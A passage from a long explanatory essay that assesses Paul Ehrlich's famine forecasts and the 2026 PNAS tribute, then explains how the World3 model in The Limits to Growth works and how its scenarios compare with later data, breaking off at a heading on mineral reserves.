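Ehrlich never accepted that he had been badly wrong. He told Retro Report in 2015 that timetables mean something "very, very different" to a person in his field than to the average person. But he had written for average people and used the dates to persuade them that the matter was urgent. Stewart Brand, a former ally who edited the *Whole Earth Catalog*, asked, "How many years do you have to not have the world end" before deciding that the reason for expecting it was wrong? In January 2023 Ehrlich defended his record on Twitter by saying that his work was always peer-reviewed, including *The Population Bomb*. According to the Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich’s Population Bomb*, he wrote, "If I'm always wrong so is science". Peer review doesn't show that a forecast will come true, because reviewers can check it only against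 the evidence available at the time.

### Ehrlich's death and the PNAS tribute

Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93. Stanford's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* describes his scientific honours, many of which, including the 1990 Crafoord Prize, were for research on animals and plants. The obituaries disagreed mostly about the famine forecast. Stanford Magazine's *Biologist who warned about population growth* acknowledged that his forecasts "may have been premature or wrong", and The New York Times also used the word "premature". "Premature" suggests that the famines are still coming, but population has more than doubled since 1968 while food per head has risen, so "wrong" is more accurate.

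Kovarik is more persuasive in calling the warnings overstated but plausible at the time. Other respected scientists had similar fears. In his 1970 Nobel lecture, Borlaug agreed with Ehrlich about population and said the new crops had won only about three decades of breathing space. It has lasted nearly twice that long, partly because population growth has slowed, as Borlaug said it must. Dorling was harsher in Nature, writing that Ehrlich had overemphasised population growth at the expense of other factors and that events had not justified this.

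The argument resumed on 18 November 2026, when the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, a leading American journal, published a tribute to Ehrlich. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, objected that it called him a "visionary" and gave his most famous book a single paragraph, which mentioned criticism of the book's "failed predictions" and put that phrase in quotation marks. Demsas credited Ehrlich with making specific predictions and argued that a scientific journal should therefore have examined how they turned out. Conservative writers were angrier. Bolt (2026), in *You Won't Believe Who a Top Science Journal Is Honoring*, attacked the decision to honour him at all, and Rotter (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich, an Unapologetic, Zero Integrity, Anti-Human*, complained that Ehrlich had never simply said he was wrong.

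A tribute to a biologist can reasonably focus mostly on biology, but the quotation marks are harder to defend because the central prediction of *The Population Bomb* failed. Demsas's title also goes too far, because one of the book's other warnings came true. Ehrlich wrote that heavy spraying kills the insects that eat pests, and that densely planted new varieties would be especially vulnerable. In Indonesia in the mid-1970s, insecticides wiped out the spiders and other predators of the brown planthopper, a rice pest, which then destroyed hundreds of thousands of tonnes of rice. The government banned 57 insecticides from rice fields in 1986, and the harvest continued to grow.

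## How The Limits to Growth modelled a collapse

Ehrlich based his forecast on a comparison of population growth with harvest growth. In *The Limits to Growth*, Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues (1972) linked population and food to industry, minerals and pollution in a computer model called World3, which simulated the years 1900 to 2100. In every published run where population or industry could grow freely, growth ended in collapse before 2100. They gave no date for a collapse in the real world, and the deadline for their main forecast is 2072. The book sold 10 million copies, according to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012).

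### The Club of Rome and the MIT team

In April 1968 Aurelio Peccei, an Italian industrialist who worked for Fiat and Olivetti, brought together thirty scientists, economists, businessmen and civil servants in Rome. The meeting led to the Club of Rome, a discussion group with about 75 members by 1970, none of whom held political office. Peccei thought governments managed the world badly because they dealt separately with problems that affected one another, such as poverty, pollution and unemployment.

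The Club of Rome found its method at a meeting in Bern in June 1970. Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had designed air-defence systems and then spent nearly fifteen years simulating companies and cities on computers, using a technique he called system dynamics. American Scientist reports that he sketched a model of the whole world on the flight home from the meeting.

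According to *Limits to Growth Revisited* (Hecox, 1976), Club members spent ten days at MIT that July, and the Volkswagen Foundation then paid $250,000 for a study. Forrester developed his sketch into a model called World2, which he published in his book *World Dynamics* (1971). His colleague Dennis Meadows led an international team of 17 that expanded World2 into World3. Donella Meadows drafted the popular account, with Jørgen Randers and William Behrens as the other authors.

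*World Dynamics* reached few readers outside universities, although its conclusions were essentially the same as those of *The Limits to Growth*. The later book's publisher hired a public relations firm and launched the book at the Smithsonian Institution in March 1972 before 250 guests. The Yale economist William Nordhaus, one of its best-known critics, later attributed its eager reception to worries about population growth and pollution in poor countries and, after 1973, about rising oil prices and slower economic growth in rich ones (Nordhaus 1992). The technical report with the full equations did not come out until 1974, so most early reviewers could not inspect the model they were arguing about.

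### Stocks, flows and loops

World3 is a set of equations that a computer solves one step at a time. They describe stocks, which are amounts at a given moment, and flows, which change those amounts. The water in a bath is a stock, and the water running in from the tap and out through the drain are flows. For population, the equation is

P(t+1) = P(t) + b × P(t) − d × P(t)

where P(t) is the number of people in year t, b is the birth rate and d is the death rate. The equation for industrial capital, meaning factories and machines, has the same form:

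K(t+1) = K(t) + s × O(t) − K(t)/L

Here K is the stock of capital, O is a year's industrial output, s is the share of output that goes into new capital, and L is the number of years an average machine lasts. Both stocks grow exponentially if the rates stay constant. In World3 the rates change because the five parts of the model affect one another.

| Part of World3 | What increases it | What reduces it |
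|---|---|---|
| Population | Births | Deaths |
| Industrial capital | Investment | Wear and tear |
| Food | New farmland, fertiliser, machinery | Erosion, building on farmland, pollution |
| Nonrenewable resources | Nothing | Industrial use |
| Persistent pollution | Industry and farming | Slow natural breakdown |

A feedback loop is a chain of causes in which a change ends up strengthening or weakening itself. Two strengthening loops drive growth in World3. More people have more babies, and more factories make more of the machines that equip new factories. Other loops check growth, and they become stronger as people approach the planet's limits. Hunger raises the death rate, poorer ores take more machinery to mine, and pollution shortens lives and damages crops. A gentler check is that couples want fewer children as industrial output per person rises. Meadows and colleagues assumed that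 this change in attitudes might take a generation or two.

The team treated the world as a single country, with one general resource and one long-lived pollutant that stood for lead, mercury, asbestos, stable pesticides and radioactive waste. They left out wars and epidemics. They based some of the hundred or so links between variables on data. For instance, they used the steel consumption of rich and poor countries to estimate how resource use rises with wealth. They guessed other links, such as the effect of worldwide pollution on life expectancy, which nobody knew. They assumed that a tenfold increase in pollution would make almost no difference and that a hundredfold increase would make a large one.

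### Why delays cause overshoot

Suppose that factories can safely release 100 tonnes of a chemical each year, and that any harm appears 20 years later. This year they release 100 tonnes, and the amount doubles every ten years. By the time people notice the first harm, factories are releasing 400 tonnes a year, four times the safe amount. Even if the factories stop that day, the harm will keep getting worse for another 20 years.

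The overshoot depends on the growth rate as well as the delay. If releases had grown by 2 per cent a year, they would have reached only 149 tonnes when the harm appeared. In general, a quantity exceeds its limit by a factor of 2^(D/T), where D is the delay and T the doubling time. Meadows and colleagues compared the problem to driving, where the driver always reacts slightly late, which is harmless at low speed but disastrous at high speed.

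World3 contains several delays. Some cancer-causing chemicals take up to 20 years to produce symptoms, and babies take about 15 years to reach childbearing age. A population can therefore keep growing for up to 70 years after couples begin having only enough children to replace themselves.

*The Limits to Growth* uses "overshoot and collapse" to mean growth past what the environment can sustain, followed by a steep fall. A population that passes this limit may drift back to a sustainable size without collapsing. It falls much further if it has damaged what it lives on, as when deer overgraze their range and the soil washes away.

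### The standard run

For the standard run, the team assumed that people would continue to behave after 1972 much as they had since 1900. The results from 1900 to 1970 roughly match history, with population rising from 1.6 billion to 3.5 billion. This is weak support for the model, because the modellers had checked their assumptions against the same seventy years, and because von Foerster's curve had fitted a much longer period and still failed.

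Resources decline first. In 1970 about 95 per cent of the original stock remains, enough for 250 years at that year's rate of use, but growing industry uses more every year. Miners turn to poorer ores and need more machinery for each tonne of metal, which leaves less capital for making everything else. If f is the share of industrial capital needed to obtain resources, yearly output is

O = K × (1 − f) / 3

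because the team assumed that three dollars' worth of capital produces one dollar's worth of goods a year. They also assumed that capital lasts 14 years on average, so about 7.1 per cent of it wears out annually. The next table takes its values of f from the technical report. To keep the arithmetic simple, it supposes that industry always invests a third of its output in new capital, whereas in World3 that share varies.

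| Resources left | Capital needed to obtain them (f) | New investment, as a share of capital | Yearly change in capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | 5% | 10.6% | +3.4% |
| 50% | 10% | 10.0% | +2.9% |
| 40% | 20% | 8.9% | +1.7% |
| 30% | 50% | 5.6% | −1.6% |
| 20% | 70% | 3.3% | −3.8% |

In this simplified version, industry begins to shrink when about 35 per cent of the original resources are still in the ground, because mining occupies so much machinery that factories can no longer replace what wears out. Using up the first 40 per cent of the resources has no effect on growth, but using up a further 30 per cent abruptly turns steady growth into decline.

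As industry declines, food and medical care per person fall too, because farmers in World3 depend on factories for fertiliser, pesticides and fuel, and hospitals depend on them for equipment. Population keeps rising for a while because there are so many young adults and habits change slowly. Eventually hunger and poor medical care push the death rate above the birth rate. Pollution also keeps rising for some time after industry peaks.

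On the published chart, industrial output peaks early in the twenty-first century and population some decades later. The Limits to Growth deliberately omits the vertical scales and says that the exact timing is "not meaningful". The modellers had the least confidence in the falling curves that made the chart famous. They warned that the model was valid only up to the point where growth ends, because they had no idea how people would behave in a collapse.

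### The other runs

The standard run depends on an estimate of the earth's resources, so the team doubled it. Doubling a supply adds little time when use is growing exponentially. If use grows by 4 per cent a year, a supply that would last 250 years at the present rate runs out in about 61 years, and one twice as large runs out in about 78.

In World3, the extra resources let industry grow until it produces more pollution than the environment can break down. As pollution accumulates, it becomes harder to absorb, so the level rises very quickly. Harvests fall and the death rate jumps. By the end of the run, people have also used up most of the extra resources.

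The team then tried removing one obstacle after another, starting each new technology in 1975.

| Changes to the model | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| None (the standard run) | Resource depletion |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, and recycling that cuts the need for new materials by three-quarters | Pollution |
| The same, with pollution per unit of output cut by three-quarters | Food shortage, when farmland runs out |
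| The same, with crop yields doubled | Pollution, because total output has grown so much |
| Perfect birth control instead of doubled yields | Food shortage, about 20 years later than without it |
| All of these together | Soil erosion, resource depletion and pollution |

Perfect birth control does not stop population growth in these runs because the team assumed that many couples would still want large families. The team concluded that technology could postpone the end of growth but not prevent it. The last run partly supports this, but it tests only one round of improvements, after which technology stays the same for more than a century.

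In the model, a stable world requires people to stop growth on purpose. In the best-known stabilised run, births equal deaths from 1975, and from 1990 industry builds only enough new capital to replace what wears out. People also recycle, control pollution, protect the soil, make goods that last longer and spend more of their income on services such as education and health care. The population settles slightly above its size in the early 1970s. Food per person is more than twice the 1970 average, and life expectancy is nearly 70 years.

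Average income in this run is about $1,800 a year in the prices of the time, three times the world average and half the American average. The team was therefore not proposing to keep the poor as they were, although many critics accused them of it. If everyone had received the average, incomes would have risen about eighteenfold in India and halved in the United States. Meadows and colleagues said little about how any government could achieve this.

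The Limits to Growth acknowledged that births could not suddenly equal deaths and presented a milder version, in which couples have perfect contraception and want two children on average. In this version the population grows much larger before it levels off, and living standards are lower, though still above those of 1970. When the team delayed the same policies until 2000, food and resources ran short before 2100. If World3 is right, it was already too late by 2000 for these policies to produce a stable world.

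### What the authors claimed

The book's introduction concludes that if the growth trends of the time continued unchanged, the world would reach the limits to growth "sometime within the next one hundred years". The most probable result would be a "rather sudden and uncontrollable decline" in population and industry. The introduction also concludes that people could change these trends and create a stable world that met everyone's basic needs, and that the sooner they started, the better their chances would be.

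The first conclusion of *The Limits to Growth* is a forecast of what will happen by 2072 if growth trends continue unchanged, so it is not yet due. The trends may not continue until then. Population growth has already slowed to less than half its 1972 rate, and if the other trends change too, nobody will be able to test the forecast as worded.

Many people remember the book as predicting disaster on particular dates, most of which come from a separate table of how long known mineral reserves would last. Another possible source is the opening quotation, in which U Thant, the UN secretary-general, warned in 1969 that countries had "perhaps ten years left" to start working together. Meadows and colleagues asked whether he was right but did not adopt his deadline.

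*The Limits to Growth* was partly to blame for the confusion about whether it was making a forecast. It said that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction", and compared its method to knowing that a ball thrown into the air will come down, but not how high it will go. But it also said that, without major changes, growth would "certainly stop within the next century", and described growth followed by collapse as the world system's basic behaviour. These are claims about the real world, so it was reasonable to read them as a forecast.

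### The critics and the replies

The most thorough early criticism was *Models of Doom* (1973), by H. S. D. Cole and colleagues at the University of Sussex, who had access to a draft of the technical report. One of the group, Christopher Freeman, called his chapter "Malthus with a Computer", though Hecox notes that he also praised the model's originality. Nordhaus published "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data" in the *Economic Journal* the same year. He mainly criticised Forrester's World2, but most of his objections also apply to World3.

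Economists objected that World3 had no prices. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, so builders switch to other materials, scrap dealers collect more of it, and mining companies look for new deposits. The MIT team replied that a price only signals a shortage, and that World3 represents people's responses directly. This is a good answer for food, since a shortage in the model automatically moves capital into farming, but a poor one for minerals. In the standard run, the only response to mineral scarcity is to spend more capital on mining, and rising costs never lead manufacturers to use less metal.

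The Sussex group objected mainly to how the model treated technology. In the model, Meadows and colleagues had improved each technology once, in 1975, with no further progress after that. When Cole and colleagues allowed small improvements every year in resource supply, pollution control and farming, they found that the collapse could be postponed indefinitely. The MIT team replied in an essay, "A Response to Sussex". According to ValoreBooks' description of *Models of Doom*, they accused the critics of applying "micro reasoning to macro problems", meaning that progress in particular industries does not prove that the whole world can keep growing.

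The Limits to Growth also argued in 1972 that cleaning up pollution becomes more expensive the further it goes. At one American sugar plant, removing the first 30 per cent of the organic waste cost less than a dollar a pound, but at 95 per cent each further pound cost $60. The team therefore thought it unrealistic to cut pollution per unit of output by more than three-quarters. That was too pessimistic for at least one pollutant they named. American emissions of lead into the air have fallen by more than 99 per cent since 1970, mainly because refiners stopped adding it to petrol, which cost far less than trying to catch it at the exhaust pipe.

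Computer models could not settle the dispute, because their results depended on what each side assumed about future inventions. An economy modelled with fixed resources and fixed technology must eventually decline, but it may not if the model assumes that technology improves forever.

Critics also complained that small changes in the assumptions produced very different futures. Meadows and colleagues had already argued that better numbers might change the date of a collapse, but that the pattern of growth and collapse came from the structure of the loops. *Acolytes of neo-Malthusian apocalypticism*, a later critique from the Foresight Institute, says that changing just three of the model's parameters by 10 per cent is enough to remove the collapse.

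The capital equation makes this believable. In the simplified version above, while resources are plentiful, investment adds 10.6 per cent to capital each year and wear removes 7.1 per cent, leaving growth of only 3.4 per cent. If machines last a tenth less time, each unit of output needs a tenth more capital, and industry invests a tenth less of its output, growth drops to 0.7 per cent a year. Industry hardly expands, so it uses resources slowly and may not overshoot before 2100. If all three change by a tenth in the other direction, growth rises to 6.4 per cent and the crisis comes sooner. *The Limits to Growth* was right that a finite stock must run down in the end, but whether this happens within a century depends on numbers that nobody knew to within 10 per cent.

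Allen examined two modified versions of the model for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World* (1975). She concluded that Forrester and Meadows had generally overstated the model's suitability as a guide to policy.

Nordhaus complained that Forrester had not taken the relationships in World2 from any data. For example, he argued that population in World2 grew faster as people became richer, whereas richer countries had lower birth rates. He also showed that the decline disappeared if technology kept improving and capital could replace scarce resources. Forrester, Low and Mass (1974), in *The debate on World dynamics*, replied that he had misread the model. They said he had varied income while holding food, crowding and pollution constant, then compared the result with real countries, where all of these differ.

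The reply answers the point about birth rates but not the wider complaint. The point about birth rates hardly applies to World3 anyway, because in that model rising incomes lead to smaller families. A modeller can defend a guess as better than leaving something out, as the MIT team did with pollution and life expectancy, but a forecast built on several guesses deserves less confidence than the team showed. A defender of the model still maintains in Resilience that Nordhaus failed to understand how complex systems work, because economists expect change to be gradual. Real systems do sometimes crash, but that doesn't show that Forrester's numbers were right.

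Nordhaus was critical but gave the MIT team some credit. In an interview in *Debate sobre el crecimiento*, the Spanish edition of Oltmans's collection, he said the team was the first to put into explicit numbers what people had grasped only as an impression. Forrester took the reviews badly. When Oltmans told him that the psychologist B. F. Skinner blamed his own bad reviews on misunderstanding or an unwillingness to face the issues, Forrester said he felt much the same.

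The remaining objection was that people in World3 do not learn. Marie Jahoda, a social psychologist in the Sussex group, argued that societies change course when conditions become intolerable, and that people can invent new social arrangements without limit. The Club of Rome had conceded part of this in the book, where it explained that the team had found no valid way to include social change. The team's stronger answer was that people would react too late, because the effects of pollution and population growth last for decades after anyone notices them.

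People began having smaller families sooner than the model allowed. Mahbub ul Haq, an economist at the World Bank, pointed out in 1972 that fertility was already falling in 56 of the 66 countries with accurate figures. He expected the world's population growth rate to level off in the 1970s and then decline, which is roughly what happened. In World3, couples in poor countries start wanting smaller families only after industry has made them richer. But China's fertility fell steeply in the 1970s, while most people there were still very poor.

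## The Limits to Growth scenarios compared with later data

*The Limits to Growth* printed its scenarios as curves running from 1900 to 2100, so researchers can compare them with later statistics. Graham Turner made the first thorough comparison in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (2008). He found that the standard run, which ends in collapse, matched the data best. Later tests have had mixed results. The standard run described the growth of the late twentieth century fairly well, but the decline that follows has not appeared. Industrial output per head, which starts to fall in about 2015 in the model, is still rising.

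### How the tests worked

Turner, then a scientist at Australia's national research agency, compared figures for 1970 to 2000 with the standard, technology and stabilised runs from 1972. The technology run combines all the technical improvements described earlier. In the stabilised run, people also have smaller families and stop expanding industry. In *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, Turner (2014) extended most of the data to 2010, though his industrial figures stopped in 2007, just before the financial crisis.

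Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, used the version of World3 that its authors had revised for a 2004 book. She also included the run with twice the resources, which ends in a pollution crisis. Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted the model itself to fit the data better. All these researchers had to find real statistics to represent World3's very broad quantities.

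| Quantity in World3 | Turner | Herrington | Nebel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | UN estimates | UN estimates | World Bank estimates |
| Births and deaths | Yearly rates | Yearly rates | Not compared |
| Industrial output per head | UN index of industrial production | A similar index; investment in buildings and machinery | A similar index |
| Food per head | Calories supplied | Calories supplied | Calories supplied |
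| Services per head | Electricity use; literacy | Schooling; health and education spending | Schooling |
| Persistent pollution | Carbon dioxide in the air | Carbon dioxide; discarded plastic | Carbon dioxide |
| Nonrenewable resources | Fossil energy left, high and low estimates | The same, plus a second set of estimates | Fossil fuel consumption |
| Welfare and ecological footprint | Not in the 1972 model | Published indices | Published indices |

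Turner measured the gap between each scenario and the data in 2000, both in level and in speed of change. He accepted gaps of up to 20 per cent in level and 50 per cent in speed. He also calculated a typical error for the whole period, taking a reading every five years:

error = √(average of (model − observed)²) / average observed value

An error of 0.1 means the scenario was typically off by about a tenth. The next table gives his results for the level in 2000, as a percentage above or below the observed figure.

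| | Standard run | Technology run | Stabilised run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0 | 0 | −25 |
| Birth rate | +15 | +5 | −30 |
| Death rate | +40 | −10 | 0 |
| Industrial output per head | +5 | +35 | +10 |
| Food per head | −5 | +100 | +25 |
| Services per head | −5 to +30 | +35 to +80 | +45 to +90 |
| Pollution | +15 | −55 | −55 |
| Resources left | −25 to −5 | 0 to +30 | −10 to +20 |

The standard run is clearly the closest of the three. Turner's own figures don't support his claim that nearly all the data agreed with it in trend as well as in level. The rate of change differed from the standard run by more than his 50 per cent limit for the death rate, resources and pollution, and for services on at least one measure.

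Turner also compared the standard run with weak alternatives. These assumed that the world immediately doubled its crop yields in 1975 or gave every couple perfect contraception, and by 2000 it was clear that neither had happened. His comparison shows that the world did not take those paths, but it left out the other runs in which people carry on much as before.

Herrington counted how often each scenario came closest to the data, accepting a match only if it met Turner's limits on both of his measures. She counted a tie for every scenario involved. Over ten variables, the technology run scored seven, the run with doubled resources six, the standard run four and the stabilised run three. No scenario qualified for the remaining two variables, food and the ecological footprint (an estimate of how much land people's consumption requires). In all four scenarios, food per head was already falling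 by the last years of her data, while the actual supply was growing.

Nebel and colleagues started from the run with doubled resources. They used a computer to vary 35 of the model's numbers one at a time, keep the changes that reduced the total error, and repeat the process until the error stopped falling. The final error was 0.272, compared with 0.332 for the standard run and 0.347 for the run with doubled resources. In the refitted model, resource depletion still causes a collapse sometime between 2024 and 2030.

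Despite this improvement of 18 per cent, the refitted model matches food, resources and human welfare less well than the standard run does. Some of its new values are also hard to believe. Pollution takes 116 years to cause harm instead of 20, and 102 per cent of working-age people are in the labour force. The largest reported change, an increase in the lifetime of machinery from 2 years to 15, looks like an error, because the original model used 14 years and machines that wore out in two would have prevented any growth.

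The search also gave different answers from different starting points. It settled on a resource stock 30 per cent larger than the standard run's when it started from doubled resources, but slightly smaller than the standard run's when it started from that run's own figure. The total errors were almost the same, so fifty years of data were not enough to determine the size of the stock, on which the date of the collapse depends.

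### Why a good fit settles little

The scenarios were still close together in 2020, as their population figures show. Herrington found the standard run, which ends in collapse, 6 per cent below the United Nations estimate of 7.8 billion (at about 7.3 billion) and the technology run 5 per cent below (at about 7.4 billion). The United Nations has since raised its estimate for 2020 to 7.9 billion, a revision about as large as the gap between the two scenarios.

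The scenarios in the 2004 version diverge later because their new policies begin in 2002 and work slowly. The technology run, for example, cuts pollution per unit of output by only 10 per cent by 2020, but by 48 per cent by 2040. Herrington warned that a few more years of data could change which scenario came closest, since small differences in rates of change had decided several of her counts.

An earlier comparison, which used data up to 2000, was even less able to show that a collapse was coming. In World3, obtaining resources takes 5 per cent of industrial capital as long as at least 60 per cent of the original stock remains, whatever its size. In the 1972 standard run, about 72 per cent was left in 2000. Until then, doubling the stock makes no difference to the model's population, food, industry or pollution. A perfect match with the data would therefore have supported the standard run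 and the run with doubled resources equally.

Continued growth was also easy to predict in 1972. Population and industry had been growing for decades, and most of the next generation's parents had already been born. United Nations demographers had forecast the population in 2000 to within about 2 per cent without any theory of collapse. The standard run's population total was even closer, partly by luck, because its birth and death rates were both too high and the errors cancelled out.

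Turner took the fit as evidence that World3 was sound more generally, arguing that a serious flaw in one part would spread through its feedback loops and spoil the match elsewhere. This is reasonable for the parts of the model that were active before 2000, but not for the links that cause the collapse. Those had hardly begun to operate, so the comparison barely tested them.

### What counts as pollution and as resources

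No real substance matches World3's single long-lived pollutant. Carbon dioxide is global, long-lasting and accurately measured, but it does harm by changing the climate rather than by poisoning people.

A researcher who uses carbon dioxide to measure pollution must also choose a baseline to subtract, because World3 sets pollution at zero in 1900. Turner subtracted 300 parts per million, roughly the 1900 level. This gave 2.7-fold growth in pollution between 1970 and 2000, and the standard run was 15 per cent too high. Herrington subtracted 297, a more exact figure for 1900. Using 297 in Turner's comparison reduces the growth to 2.5-fold and puts the standard run about 22 per cent too high, just outside Turner's limit. Subtracting the pre-industrial level of about 280 would put it nearly 60 per cent too high.

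Herrington used both carbon dioxide and discarded plastic as stand-ins for pollution. Pollution in the standard run was 20 per cent too low compared with one series and 64 per cent too high compared with the other. The match with American lead emissions, which have almost disappeared, would have been even worse.

Even if measured pollution matched the model, that would not show that the model is right about the damage pollution does. According to Turner, pollution in World3 has to reach 40 times its 1970 level before it cuts life expectancy by 10 per cent. At 2000 levels, the loss is about 0.2 per cent, far too small to detect in mortality figures.

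The choice matters even more for resources. Turner assumed that metals would not run short and counted only energy. He estimated the original stock at 60,000 exajoules without most of the world's coal and 150,000 exajoules with it. On the low estimate, 76 per cent of the stock remained in 2000, close to the standard run. On the high estimate, 91 per cent remained, close to the technology run.

Since 2000 people have burned roughly another 11,000 exajoules of fossil fuel, and they now burn about 500 a year. That leaves a little under 60 per cent of the low estimate and about 84 per cent of the high one. In the simplified version of World3 set out earlier, industry begins to shrink when about 35 per cent is left. At the present rate of use, that would happen in the mid-2050s on the low estimate and in the 2170s on the high one. Consumption will change, so neither date is a forecast. But even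 on the low estimate, industry would begin to shrink some forty years later than in the standard run.

Turner reached a more urgent conclusion in 2014 by concentrating on oil. He estimated that people had used about half of the conventional oil, and that producing oil took 5 to 10 per cent of the energy it yielded. This roughly matches the share of capital used to obtain resources in World3 when half of them are gone, so he argued that the mechanism of collapse was already visible. But industry in the simplified model is still growing by almost 3 per cent a year at that point. The collapse comes when the share is several times larger, and Turner had no data for that part of the curve. When he reduced the capital needed for extraction in the model, the collapse came ten to twenty years later and was steeper.

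The later tests did not solve this problem. Nebel and colleagues used fossil fuel consumption, which measures how fast people are using the stock, not how much is left. Herrington gave the standard run and the run with doubled resources the same curve, reasoning that both start at 100 per cent in 1900. But taking the same amount from twice the stock uses up half as large a share, so the two curves should have separated decades ago. Her test therefore could not tell these scenarios apart by the one variable that should distinguish them.

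The most recent academic study, *Numerical Optimization in System Dynamics Models* (Costa-Alves, Gourdain and Gallard, 2026), used a much faster search method to fit all five parts of World3 to historical data at once. It reports weaknesses in both the model's assumptions and some of the statistics chosen to represent its variables.

### The turning points

The dates in the table are Turner's readings of the 1972 standard run. Meadows and colleagues warned readers not to rely on the exact timing, so a difference of a few years would prove nothing.

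| | Standard run | Recent figures |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial output per head | Falls steeply from about 2015 | Roughly a tenth higher in 2025 than in 2015 |
| Food per head | Falls as industry declines | Still rising, at almost 3,000 kilocalories a day |
| Death rate | Rises from about 2020 | About 7.5 per 1,000 in 2019, nearly 9 in 2021 and 7.6 in 2024 |
| Population | Falls from about 2030, by half a billion a decade | Growing by about 70 million a year |

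The economist John Quiggin proposed a test of Turner's date. In *Is global collapse imminent?*, a blog post first published in 2014, Quiggin (2015) asked whether anybody would back a prediction that world industrial output per head would fall by 5 per cent or more in about 2015 and then continue to decline steeply. He promised to admit he was wrong in 2016 if this happened. Output per head grew in both 2015 and 2016. It fell sharply in 2020, when governments closed workplaces to slow the pandemic, but recovered in 2021.

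By the last years of Herrington's data, industrial output per head had almost stopped growing in the standard run, while both of her real-world measures were still rising. In the run with doubled resources, it grew at a rate within 5 per cent of that of one of those measures.

Nebel and colleagues thought they could see the start of a downturn. They pointed out that the UN's Human Development Index had begun to fall in 2019, the schooling index had followed in 2021, and the death rate had risen in 2020 for the first time since 1964. The pandemic explains these changes better than a shortage of resources does, and the death rate and the development index have since recovered. Nebel and colleagues acknowledged that World3 can't reproduce short crises and that nobody should rely on the timing of its peaks.

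The slump in Nebel and colleagues' refitted model had not arrived by 2025, according to *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* (Warm, 2026), a guest post on a blog sympathetic to the model. Warm blamed the pandemic for distorting the data. He adjusted only the initial stock of resources until the model's industrial output followed world motor vehicle production, which gave a stock about a fifth larger and a peak at about the present. Vehicles are a small part of industry, and he admitted that production up to 2025 fitted three different stocks about equally well. Turner had earlier put the peak at about 2015, and Nebel and colleagues had put it in the early 2020s. Because the estimated peak has moved with each new set of data, the model can't yet be used to predict when growth will end.

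United Nations demographers expect the death rate to rise slowly over the coming decades even if medicine keeps improving, because a larger share of the world's people will be old. A rise after 2020 would therefore not be evidence for the standard run, even though the standard run also predicts one. Life expectancy is a better test because it does not depend on how many old people there are. It fell by almost two years during the pandemic, but by 2024 it had reached 73.3 years, above its earlier peak.

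The standard run described the world well until about 2000, but its match with industry has become steadily worse since about 2015. In 2014 Turner suggested that the early stages of collapse could come within a decade, but they did not. Nebel and colleagues placed the collapse between 2024 and 2030. That period has not ended, although the collapse would now have to begin very soon.

### On the collapse path, or simply wrong?

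The dispute about *The Limits to Growth* confuses what the book says with what has happened in the world. Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish political scientist and prominent critic of environmental pessimism, has written that the book belongs in the dustbin of history. Turner names him among the writers who spread the idea that it had predicted collapse before 2000. Turner is right that the book did not predict this, since industry is still growing in 2000 in every scenario he examined, and Herrington says that all the downturns in the books' charts come after that year.

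Turner, drawing on a book by Ugo Bardi, traces the mistake's popularity to "Dr. Doom", a 1989 article in Forbes magazine. By 2002 even the United Nations Environment Programme was repeating the mistake. Some critics took their dates from the table of mineral reserves in The Limits to Growth, using the column that assumed no new discoveries and ignoring the next one, which assumed reserves five times as large.

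Lomborg's claims about the world are stronger. He shares the economists' view that scarcity brings new supplies and substitutes, and adds that richer countries clean up their pollution. For food and minerals, the past fifty years have been much closer to his view than to the standard run. His argument works less well for carbon dioxide, which is still accumulating in the air. He also can't show that substitutes will always arrive in time.

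*Limits to Growth was right about collapse*, a 2025 article, says that the standard run has industrial output declining from the mid-2020s and population from the mid-2030s. Its title credits the book with predicting events that had not yet happened. Turner was more careful and wrote that the agreement with data did not completely validate the model. Critics had removed the collapse by changing three of the model's numbers by 10 per cent. When Turner repeated their experiment, industrial output per head stayed level for decades and then fell, so the changes had only postponed the collapse. This is a fair defence of the general pattern, but it weakens his case that collapse was imminent, because if changes of 10 per cent can move the date by decades, a good match up to 2010 is very weak evidence about what will happen in 2030.

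Many defenders of the book care more about its general message than about World3. ICREA's *50 years after the Limits to Growth report* summarises a recent review of research, which found growing evidence that endless economic growth is incompatible with the planet's wellbeing. That may be true even if the standard run is wrong about resources, since climate change could do great damage in a world with plenty of coal. Equally, showing that one 1972 scenario had the wrong date does little to support the view that growth can continue for centuries.

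### What to watch until the mid-2040s

Quiggin's threshold, a 5 per cent fall in world industrial output per head, is a good starting point. Such a fall would support the standard run if output was still lower ten years later, but not if it recovered quickly, as in 2009 and 2020. A long war or another pandemic could also depress output for years, so observers would need signs that scarce resources were the cause.

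The clearest sign that the central mechanism of the standard run was at work would be a rising share of investment going into mines and wells. The International Energy Agency put investment in oil, gas and coal supply at about $1.1 trillion in 2025, roughly 4 per cent of world investment. Its share of industrial investment alone, which is closer to the measure used in World3, must be higher. If that share quadrupled while output of fuel and metals stagnated, the mechanism would be at work.

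If calories per head and life expectancy fell across most regions for five or ten years, that would be evidence for the standard run. A peak in population alone would not be, because smaller families could cause one while people lived longer than ever. In the standard run, the death rate rises, and the birth rate also rises because health services and birth control break down. Fewer births and longer lives would therefore be evidence against it, even if population began to fall in the 2030s.

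If industrial output, food and life expectancy are all higher in 2045 than now, and mining still takes a small share of investment, the standard run will have been wrong by about thirty years. The run with doubled resources would still be possible, since its decline begins later. Evidence for it would be harvests falling for many years despite plenty of fertiliser, and deaths from heat or poisoning rising, while there was still enough fuel and metal.

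## Forecasts that metals and oil would run out

*The Limits to Growth* used a computer model, World3, that combined all nonrenewable resources into one stock, large enough to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. The dates that critics usually mock come from a separate table in the book, which lists 19 minerals and fuels and gives gold nine years and oil twenty. The book calculated these lifetimes from known reserves and did not predict that gold or oil would run out by those dates, although some of its wording suggested that it did. Mining companies keep adding to their reserves. Since 1970 the world has mined two and a half times that year's copper reserves, yet copper reserves are now three and a half times as large as they were then.

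### Why reserves grow

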